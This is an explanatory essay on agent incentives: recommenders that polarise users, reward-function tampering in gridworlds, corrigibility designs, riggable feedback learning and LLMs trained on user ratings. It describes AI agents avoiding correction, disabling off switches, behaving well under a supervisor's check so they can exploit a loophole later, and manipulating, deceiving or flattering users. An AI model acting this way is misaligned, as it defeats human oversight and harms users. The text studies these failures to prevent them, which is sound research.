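Suppose polarising posts are more popular and get 6 clicks whatever the user's opinions are. The recommender shows them, and the user's opinions become extreme. The posts would have got 6 clicks even if the user had stayed moderate, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion and no intent to influence it. But every optimal policy changes the user's opinions compared with a baseline of neutral posts, so there is an impact incentive.

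The table compares this case with the earlier ones. Neutral posts are the baseline and earn 5 clicks from a moderate user in every case. The diagram has no separate node for appeal.

| Polarising posts, moderate user | Bonus for extreme opinions | Posts shown | Control incentive on opinion | Intent | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Polarising | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | Neutral | Yes | No | No |
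| 6 | 3 | Polarising | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | Polarising | No | No | Yes |

Carey describes the impact incentive as the more inclusive concept. It is more inclusive in that more graphs admit it, but the half-click case has a control incentive and no impact incentive, because the recommender does exactly what the baseline does. If the baseline were polarising posts, every entry in the last column would be reversed.

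The case with 6 clicks and a bonus of 3 is difficult for anyone worried about tampering, because the recommender benefits from changing its users but would have shown them the same posts anyway. If those posts got only 4 clicks from a moderate user, it would still show them, but only for their effect on opinion. Intent may be the right concept for assigning blame, but a designer has good reason to check for the control incentive, which is present whether the posts get 6 clicks or 4.

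An impact incentive suggests a different remedy from a control incentive. Several researchers have proposed *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for moving a variable away from a baseline value. Carey points out that this penalty creates an instrumental control incentive, because the agent's utility now depends on keeping the variable at its baseline. He thinks this is appropriate when designers know how the variable should behave and want the agent to defend it, for instance against political content creators who are radicalising users. If designers object only to deliberate manipulation and are happy for users to discover new interests, he recommends removing the control incentive instead.

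### Side effects that follow the reward

Carey and colleagues suggested doing this for the recommender by rewarding it for the clicks it predicts the user would have made if their opinions had not changed. No path to the objective then runs through the influenced opinions. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that the agent may still manipulate people's opinions.

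One example is a mobile game in which an AI system picks a new player's opponent and earns reward when the player buys equipment. Losing to an expert with an expensive weapon may convince the player that the weapon wins fights. The designers therefore reward the system for the purchases it predicts the player would make if their ranking of weapons had not changed. This works if the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns the same skills from either opponent, so only the ranking differs. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent it picks.

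In another version of the example, an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword and is again no better than the longsword. A player who loses to a mace also starts to learn how to fight with one.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Player's skill | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Equal | Sword | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace is better | Mace | Mace |
| Mace | Equal | Mace | Never observed |

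The new objective needs a prediction for the last row, and the data are consistent with two. If purchases follow rankings, the player will buy the longsword, and the system gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the mace. If purchases follow skills, the player will buy the mace, and the system will keep choosing that opponent and distorting players' rankings. More data might include a few players who fit the last row, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on the artist's behaviour.

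In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers who developed the concept agreed that a variable without a control incentive may still be influenced. The concept was meant to capture only an agent's instrumental goals, and Everitt and colleagues added "instrumental" to its name to make this clear. This reply is correct as a defence of the theorem. If the system predicts purchases from skill, a diagram with a node for skill shows a path from the system's choice of opponent through skill to predicted purchases. The system has an incentive to control skill, and the ranking changes along with skill.

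Another commenter proposed holding skill at its original value as well, but noted that each such substitution makes the system worse at earning purchases in the real world. The commenter also gave an example in which the method helps. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the visitor either clicks on each one or leaves. Visitors click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts would earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. A system that ignores the change in taste predicts only about 0.66 clicks from five panda posts, so it shows cats, which don't change the visitor's tastes.

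Armstrong replied that the problem is more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. This seems right. An agent that knocks a camera by accident may leave it pointing anywhere, and is as likely to lower its reward as to raise it. But the distortion of players' rankings goes the same way every time, because it accompanies something the system does use to earn reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) acknowledge that their method for removing control incentives is safe only if side effects on the variable are unlikely to be harmful, and they call proving this an open challenge.

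Armstrong and Gorman point to one kind of counterfactual that avoids the problem: one based on a random future event that the agent cannot affect, similar to the coin toss in Armstrong's oracles. Such an event carries no information about what the agent does now, unlike opinions and camera images, which the agent's actions change.

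## When does an agent gain by changing its reward function?

Everitt and colleagues represent reward function tampering in a diagram by extending a Markov decision process so that the reward function's setting, Θₜ, can change at every time step. The next setting depends on the current setting, the intended setting Θ*, the state Sₜ and the agent's action Aₜ. The model therefore covers both a user's corrections to the function and the agent's own changes.

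At each step the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so its first action can affect the next reward in two ways:

through the state: A₁ → S₂ → R₂

through the reward function: A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The designers want the agent to earn reward through the state. But Θ₂ also lies on a directed path from the action to a reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃ shows that a single change can continue to increase reward at later steps. The agent gains nothing from a change, though, if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

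### A grid with adjustable rewards

Everitt and colleagues add three kinds of square to their grid of rocks and diamonds: one for a user, one that sets the value of a diamond and one that sets the value of a rock. The observed reward at each step is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each time the agent steps on a value square, that value flips between −1 and +1. When it steps on the user's square, the user sets both values as intended, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The designers expect the agent to step on the user's square and keep off the value squares, so breaking either condition counts as tampering.

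The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. Suppose all three fit in the goal area. A standard agent, which maximises observed reward, does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything. It can do this by walking around the user and stepping once on the diamond's value square. It then observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. If it let the user correct the function and brought in only the diamond, it would observe a reward of 1.

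### Scoring the future with today's function

Designers could try to isolate or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. They prefer to change what the agent maximises. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, an agent choosing at time k scores every future state with the function it has at time k:

standard agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

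current-function agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

To do this, the agent needs a model that predicts future states and a way to evaluate the reward function on states that have not occurred. It predicts the states each possible policy would lead to, scores them with Θₖ, and takes the first action of the best policy. At the next step it plans again with Θₖ₊₁. The agent might prefer a different Θₖ, but Θₖ was fixed before it acted, so the causal diagram has no path from the action to Θₖ.

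In the grid, the initial function assigns +1 to each rock and −1 to each diamond. By that function, collecting everything is worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step and collecting only the rocks is worth 2. Changing the value of a diamond would not alter either score, so this agent, unlike the standard one, gains nothing by doing it.

The idea is older than the diagrams. Jürgen Schmidhuber used it for the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. Bill Hibbard reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that change themselves only when the change strictly increases expected utility. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues pointed out that Hibbard had shown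 only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, so other optimal policies might still do damage. They considered an agent that judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how a modification would change its later behaviour. They proved that every optimal policy for such an agent is safe, meaning that whatever the agent turns itself into will still act optimally by the original function in every situation it actually reaches.

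### Planning for a change of goal, or ignoring it

A current-function agent can undo its own work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, then push them out again to make room for diamonds after the user corrects its reward function. The agent's preferred plan changes because the function it plans with has changed, which is called *time-inconsistency*. Everitt and colleagues distinguish *TI-considering* agents, which take such changes into account when they plan, from *TI-ignoring* agents, which do not.

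A TI-considering agent plans backwards from the last time step. For every state and reward function it might have by then, it works out which action it would choose. It uses those predictions to work out its choice one step earlier, and so on back to the present. In the diagram, each action belongs to a separate agent, because each may serve a different function. The path that matters is

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

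where the agent at time 1 scores R₃ with Θ₁. Changing Θ₂ no longer raises a reward directly, but it changes what the agent will do next. In the grid, a visit to the user would lead the agent to collect a diamond later, and today's function counts a diamond as −1. The agent therefore walks around the user, leaves the value squares alone and gathers rocks. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents in general would protect their goals for this reason.

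A TI-ignoring agent plans as if the policy it picks today will control all its later actions. It does not predict future reward functions, so its planning objective contains no path from Θ₂ to a reward. In the grid, it sets out to gather rocks. A wall blocks the way to its right, and the shortest route runs through the user's square. The agent takes that route, the user corrects the reward function, and at the next step the agent plans to gather diamonds.

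The table gives the result for each agent, again assuming that everything fits in the goal area.

| Agent | Final value of a diamond | Final value of a rock | Brings to the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1 | +1 | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | −1 | +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | +1 | −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

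Evaluating future outcomes with the current reward function is not enough to prevent tampering. The TI-considering agent never touches the value squares, but it tampers by avoiding the user and does even worse than the standard agent by the intended measure.

The TI-ignoring agent's success depends partly on the layout of the grid, because it has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out. It would gather rocks indefinitely if the user stood in a far corner, and it would also step on a value square if one lay on its shortest route. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *weakly corrigible* if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent would also have an incentive to keep such updates possible, for example by repairing a broken communication channel. TI-ignoring planning provides only weak corrigibility. Everitt and colleagues say the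 choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues favoured the "realistic" agent, which plans for its own changes, over the "ignorant" agent, which does not. They warned that an ignorant agent might damage itself because it is indifferent to what it will become. But they measured performance by the initial utility function, which they assumed captured what the designers wanted. They acknowledged that a realistic agent would resist correction if it did not. In the grid, the initial function is faulty, so the ignorant agent does better.

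### The three assumptions

These conclusions depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to show that the only incentive TI-considering agents can have regarding the reward function is to preserve it. They need two of these assumptions, privacy and a state-based reward function, to show that TI-ignoring agents have no incentive to influence it at all.

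The reward function must be *private*, meaning that its setting has no direct effect on the state of the world. Suppose instead that other agents can read it and cooperate only with agents whose functions reward cooperation. An agent could then rewrite its function to win their help, and gain by the standards of its current function. The path is A₁ → Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃, and it is open to both kinds of agent. Privacy looks hard to guarantee outside a grid environment, since people who can inspect a system's reward function may treat the system differently depending on what they find.

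The function must also be *uninformative*. Given the current state and the agent's action, the reward functions it has had so far must provide no further information about the next state. This condition fails if a user's response to a change in the function reveals useful information about the world. A TI-considering agent might then alter its function to see how the user repairs it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to do this, because it plans as if it will not observe any later reward function.

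Finally, the current reward function must be *state-based*, meaning that the score it gives a future step depends on the state at that step and not on the reward function in force by then. If it instead scores the step by the later function's output, the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ returns, and the agent can again gain by changing the later function to output higher rewards.

The 2016 paper gives the example of a chess-playing agent that evaluates the future using its later utility functions. The agent types its moves into a text interface, and its utility at each step is between 0 and 1. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If γ is the discount factor, its total utility is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, however badly it plays. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to keep collecting this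 utility, and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. An agent that evaluates the future using its original function would not type the command, because it would then stop trying to win. It might still alter the chess program to report false wins, but that would be observation tampering.

### Which algorithms ignore later changes?

The agents described so far plan with an explicit model of the world, but many reinforcement learning algorithms simply adjust their behaviour after each reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked which of these algorithms learn to take outside interference into account. They used a *modified-action Markov decision process*, in which something may replace the action the policy selects, as when a supervisor overrides a robot. A new reward function also changes what an agent does later, so the results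 are also relevant to time-inconsistency.

Three of the four algorithms they tested keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that will follow action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards R + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in it. They differ in which action they use for a′:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
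- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually carried out, even if a supervisor chose it.

The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries out variations on a policy and favours those that earn the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best if the supervisor never overrode an action, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the action it is currently choosing, and in some environments it has no stable solution to converge on. The evolution strategy's objective accounts for every override.

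In one experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, but a random 10% of the time it gets the option it did not choose. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a loophole in it earns 1 in the simulation and 3 for real. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the loophole there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3. The last column of the table shows the average reward that follows from these rules.

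| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real task | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. An honest agent that chose the real task and always completed it would score 1.8 on average. Empirical Sarsa avoids the supervisor by staying in the simulation, while the evolution strategy behaves well in the simulation so that it can exploit the loophole outside it. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms with the lowest scores may be preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

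Two further tests show the drawback of ignoring interference. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so makes its later actions partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. As before, each algorithm either accepted correction or avoided accidents, but not both. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests only by treating the two kinds of interference differently, for instance by modelling the effects of whisky as part of how the world works.

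Whether an algorithm ignores interference depends on the objective it satisfies once it has finished learning. Earlier researchers had seen Q-learning and Sarsa differ in this way and suspected that the cause was that Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns the value of a different policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores interference. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the diagram for this model, because readers could take the original to mean that, before deciding, the agent sees whether its action has been modified. In the corrected version, the agent sees only the state.

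An ordinary Q-learning agent can still learn to tamper with its reward function. If it trains on observed reward and can see the value squares, it can learn that stepping on one leads to more reward. Ignoring later changes to the function helps only if the agent also evaluates future outcomes with its current function. In an early experiment, Everitt and colleagues trained an agent that did both. It learned one estimate for diamonds in the goal area and another for rocks, and the current reward function determined which one it maximised. The reward function on this grid started out correct, but the agent could change it by pushing a word. A standard agent soon learned to do so and collected rocks, which were more plentiful. The current-function agent left the word alone and was much better at collecting diamonds, although it earned less observed reward.

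### When today's function is wrong

That experiment gave the agent a readable reward function with two settings. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a version for agents that have to learn what they value. On their grid, each diamond in the goal area adds 1 to the reward per step and each rock subtracts 1, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to +10. The agent first trains on a copy of the grid without the switch, where it learns a model of the reward and an estimate of future returns.

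On the full grid, the agent checks any experience whose reward differs from its reward model's prediction. It trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, and predicts how each would behave from the start of the task. It then scores both copies using its current reward model and estimates. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience. Ordinary Q-learning with neural networks learned to exploit the switch. With the check, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the intended reward.

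A much simpler method did equally well on this grid. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent keep learning from the model's scores, without checking new experiences. This matched training on the intended reward in five of their seven tasks, so a fixed, reasonably accurate reward function was enough in those cases. The method failed badly on a task where the frozen model was inaccurate, while the agent that checked new experiences still did well.

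With this check, the agent predicts how learning would change its later behaviour and judges the result by its present values, much as a TI-considering agent does. The method has a similar weakness. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial reward model can entrench bad preferences, and the method needs initial data free of reward hacking. When they skipped the initial training in one of their tasks, the agent did no better than the ordinary learner.

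The problem is harder when the change is to how a person judges outcomes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates being shown them at −100 at first, but at +100 once they have won him over. If there are more than two steps and the system scores each one by Bob's preferences at that step, it will always show him conspiracy theories, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

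If the system scores every step by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when it starts, a system following the same rule will permanently show him conspiracy theories, even though he would return to his original views if it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Replanning with Bob's latest preferences at every step, as a TI-ignoring agent would, does not help him, because the system's own actions keep those preferences in place. The TI-ignoring agent did well on the grid because a user with the right reward function was in its path. There is no such user in Bob's case, and the model does not specify which of his preferences is the intended one.

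## Can an agent learn from feedback without gaining by steering it?

Designers who train a reward function on human feedback expect it to change as the feedback arrives. If the agent is already acting by then, it can influence what people say and so steer training toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy. An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function, ignoring later changes, has no reason to influence the feedback, but it also has no reason to ask for it. Ideally, an agent would seek feedback without trying to influence it.

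### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child choosing a career. The child asks one parent for advice and adopts whichever reward function that parent names. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives a reward of 1, because it is easier to succeed as a banker.

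In general, a learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) once the agent has completed a history h of actions and observations. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

It therefore scores each possible history with the reward function it would have learned by the end of that history.

Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". It asks its mother, because 10 is more than 1. The child learns nothing from her answer and has in effect picked its own reward function. Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever function applies.

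| | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function | Function learned | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher under both functions. The child still asks its mother, because it compares a score of 9 under one function with a score of 1 under the other.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change, so that the agent's history is merely evidence about those facts:

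P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible environment. In a causal diagram of an uninfluenceable process, no path leads from the policy to the reward function.

The rule "do what the parent says" can be uninfluenceable or riggable, depending on what the child believes about its parents. If the child knows that they agree but not which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer. If it knows that they disagree and which career each will name, the process is riggable. The process can also be unriggable but still influenceable. This happens when each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The child cannot shift the odds by choosing whom to ask, but when the parents disagree, that choice still determines the career.

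Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

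Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse is only partly true. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function. The two processes also lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent would still lose on purpose if its learning process were replaced with the uninfluenceable one. Designers still have to choose the right target, even though uninfluenceable learning guarantees that the agent cannot change it.

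### Treating feedback as evidence

In *direct learning*, the reward depends on the user's true preference, Θ*, which the agent never observes. Feedback is only evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed such a design in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call these problems assistance games. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, arrows lead from Θ* to every reward and every piece of feedback, and information links lead from the feedback to the agent's later actions. The diagram no longer has a node for the implemented reward function.

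The agent chooses an action as follows:

1. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible Θ*, and a likelihood, which specifies how probable each piece of feedback would be if a given Θ* were the true one.
2. For each policy, it predicts the states and feedback that might follow.
3. At the end of each predicted future, it updates its beliefs about Θ* using all the feedback in that future, and scores the states by those beliefs.
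4. It averages the scores for each policy and takes the first action of the best one.

The third step must include feedback the agent has not yet received. If the agent planned with its current best guess instead, it would see no benefit in asking the user anything.

On the grid with adjustable rewards, suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds and not rocks, or the reverse. Diamonds and rocks are then each worth 0 on average, so the agent expects no reward from bringing either to the goal area. If it visits the user first, it learns which they want and brings either the one diamond, for a reward of 1 per step, or the two rocks, for 2. That averages 1.5, so the agent goes to the user as soon as it can, even if the user is in a far corner. It gains nothing from the squares that set the value of rocks and diamonds, because a setting it has changed itself is no evidence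 of what the user wants.

The same reasoning applies to manipulation. Suppose the agent could pressure the user into saying "rocks". A user under pressure would say "rocks" whatever they actually wanted, so the answer would leave the agent's beliefs at one half each. More generally, if the agent predicts feedback and interprets it with the same model, its expected belief after hearing the feedback equals its current belief. It can expect to become more certain, but not to shift toward a particular answer.

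Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent's only incentive regarding feedback is to make it more informative about Θ*. The proof adapts their three assumptions about the reward function to feedback. One of the adapted assumptions fails if users act on their own preferences, because those preferences then directly affect the state of the world.

### What the user would have said

A *counterfactual reward function* is the one the user would have specified if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent maximises whatever reward function somebody puts in an envelope over the next hour, so it can write its own. It would gain nothing by doing this if it instead maximised the function somebody *would* have put there if nobody had switched the agent on, because its own note is not evidence of what that function would have been.

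To evaluate a policy, the agent predicts the states it would actually reach and the changes the user would make to the reward function. From these predictions it infers facts about the user, which it uses to work out how the reward function would have changed under the safe policy. It then scores the actual states with that hypothetical function. The diagram has two copies of most nodes, one for the actual world and one for the hypothetical world. Each reward depends on the actual state and on the hypothetical reward function, which the agent's actions cannot affect.

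On the grid of rocks and diamonds, suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user corrects the reward function, it can predict that the safe policy would have led to a reward function that rewards diamonds. It then collects the diamond without needing to visit the user.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this design on a grid version of the career problem. Money is one square north of the start, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent gives each career function equal weight until it reaches a parent, then sticks with that parent's answer. The safe policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one.

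| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Its own estimate of its reward | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

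In the first case, the standard agent walks to its mother for an answer it can already predict, because only the actual answer changes its reward function. In the second case, it avoids both parents because either would tell it to be a doctor. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the right square in both cases and asks the mother only when it needs to know what she will say.

### Interrogation, likelihoods and ignored corrections

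Both designs give the agent an incentive to gather information. Designers usually want this, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn their preferences faster. The definition of uninfluenceable learning does not rule this out. The harm to the user deters the agent only if it already believes that the user objects to interrogation strongly enough.

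Direct learning also depends heavily on the likelihood, which describes how preferences lead to feedback. The agent never observes Θ* or the true reward, so it cannot check this connection from experience, and the designer has to specify it. Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want. That assumption fails for feedback the agent has tampered with, because a user under pressure may say things that do not serve their aims. If the agent learns from experience that pressure produces the answer "rocks", but interprets that answer with a likelihood that ignores pressure, its expected beliefs will depend on what it does, which makes the learning process riggable again.

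*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that a robot's beliefs depend on the human's whole policy, not just the action it sees, because the policy determines how likely that action was under each preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that people are often still learning how to get what they want, so their early actions can be poor evidence of their preferences. Computation may be a smaller obstacle than it once seemed, since *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackles an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions, but a designer with a faster algorithm still has to choose the right likelihood for the human's actions.

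Everitt and colleagues say that the counterfactual design avoids this problem if the user's corrections follow stable rules that the agent can learn. This claim seems too strong for the version in their pseudo-code, which still starts from a prior over intended reward functions and a model of how each one leads to corrections. A designer can leave out the prior and the model only if the agent can work out from data alone what the user would have done.

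Either kind of agent may also ignore a real correction. A direct learner disregards feedback that its likelihood treats as uninformative, which is sensible when the feedback is wrong but dangerous when the likelihood is wrong. A counterfactual agent disregards any correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, and this can include corrections that the agent's own behaviour made necessary. For example, if the agent pushes rocks in front of a door, the user may add a penalty for blocking doors. Under the safe policy, the agent would have stood beside the user and no rock would have moved, so the hypothetical reward function contains no such penalty.

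Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with an agent that ignores possible changes to the learning process. Such an agent would not resist if the user replaced a faulty process with one that outputs the current reward function. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes a method that works for nearly any goal, including goals that don't involve learning what people want. The agent can freely refuse any update, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing one. Each action earns the total reward the agent predicts would follow if it refused updates, even if it accepts them, plus a small bonus for accepting.

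In one of Hudson's examples, the shortest route to a target crosses a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables such requests. Under the transformed goal, the agent does best by taking the direct route and accepting any shutdown request. The method relies on every way of blocking updates having at least a small drawback for the agent. The agent also values actions as though no update will come, so it has no more reason to seek out corrections than an agent that plans with its current reward function.

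### When the preferences themselves change

Direct learning assumes that there is one true preference to discover. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, where the person's cognitive state θ changes along with the state of the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. The cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original and altered preferences favour opposite policies. Carroll and colleagues add that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so it may not be possible to tell from the mathematics alone which preferences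 should count.

They define a system as influencing a person if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person in this sense. This is closer to an impact incentive than to an instrumental control incentive, since it also covers changes that the system does not use to earn reward.

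Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives, and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | By their preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial | By their preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
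| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had under inaction | Can still change them, and cannot aim to improve on their natural course |
| Constrained real-time | As in real-time, but allows only policies that leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic | By their current preferences, one step ahead | Still allows influence that pays immediately |
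| Privileged | By one reward function that designers consider correct | Designers must decide which one |
| ParetoUD | Must do at least as well as inaction by every reachable reward function, with no such policy clearly better | May allow only inaction |

The natural-shifts objective closely resembles a counterfactual reward function with inaction as the safe policy. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows its weakness. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will pursue it only if an AI assistant encourages him, and he will hate it if he becomes one. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so the objective scores his life by that ambition and favours encouraging him. He becomes a poet and rates his life at −10 per step. The assistant gains nothing from changing Derek's preferences, but they change anyway as a side effect of giving him what he originally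 wanted.

Shortening a system's planning period helps prevent only some kinds of influence. In a simplified setting where a person's preferences can change once and never change back, Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the planning period is long enough, real-time scoring favours influence whenever the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than anything achievable without it. A system that plans one step ahead would not give up immediate reward to bring about such a change. But it might show clickbait to get a click now, even though this would reduce the user's trust later. A longer planning period would take that loss into account. One-step training, as in *MONA*, is therefore not enough to prevent influence that raises reward immediately.

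All of these results assume that the designers know every preference the person could have and how each action would change it, so better inference would not remove the ambiguity. Some later work keeps the problem manageable by assuming that the assistant cannot influence preferences. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round but fixes them all before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect them.

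Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is unavoidable because even asking about a preference can shape it. People favour a medical treatment more when a doctor gives its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the probabilities are the same. If they are right, a diagram of direct learning needs an arrow from the agent's question to the preference it is meant to reveal, and the learning is no longer uninfluenceable. They propose that designers govern how preferences develop, for instance by limiting manipulation and favouring changes that people endorse on reflection. The design would then depend on someone deciding which influences are acceptable.

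### Language models and the people who rate them

Experiments with chatbots have directly tested whether training on feedback teaches a model to steer that feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on positive and negative ratings from users played by other language models. In single-exchange, therapy-style conversations, a model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who would reward it for this. When only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved appropriately with the rest. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped a booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. These experiments show that training can find such strategies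 when they exist, but not how often real users would reward them, since the users were simulated.

Studies with people give mixed evidence on whether users' choices reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices more accurate on average, and found little sign that users' choices favour more harmful sycophancy. Training a system on which chatbot people prefer would thus give it some incentive to flatter them, though the flattery need not make their decisions worse than they would be without AI advice.

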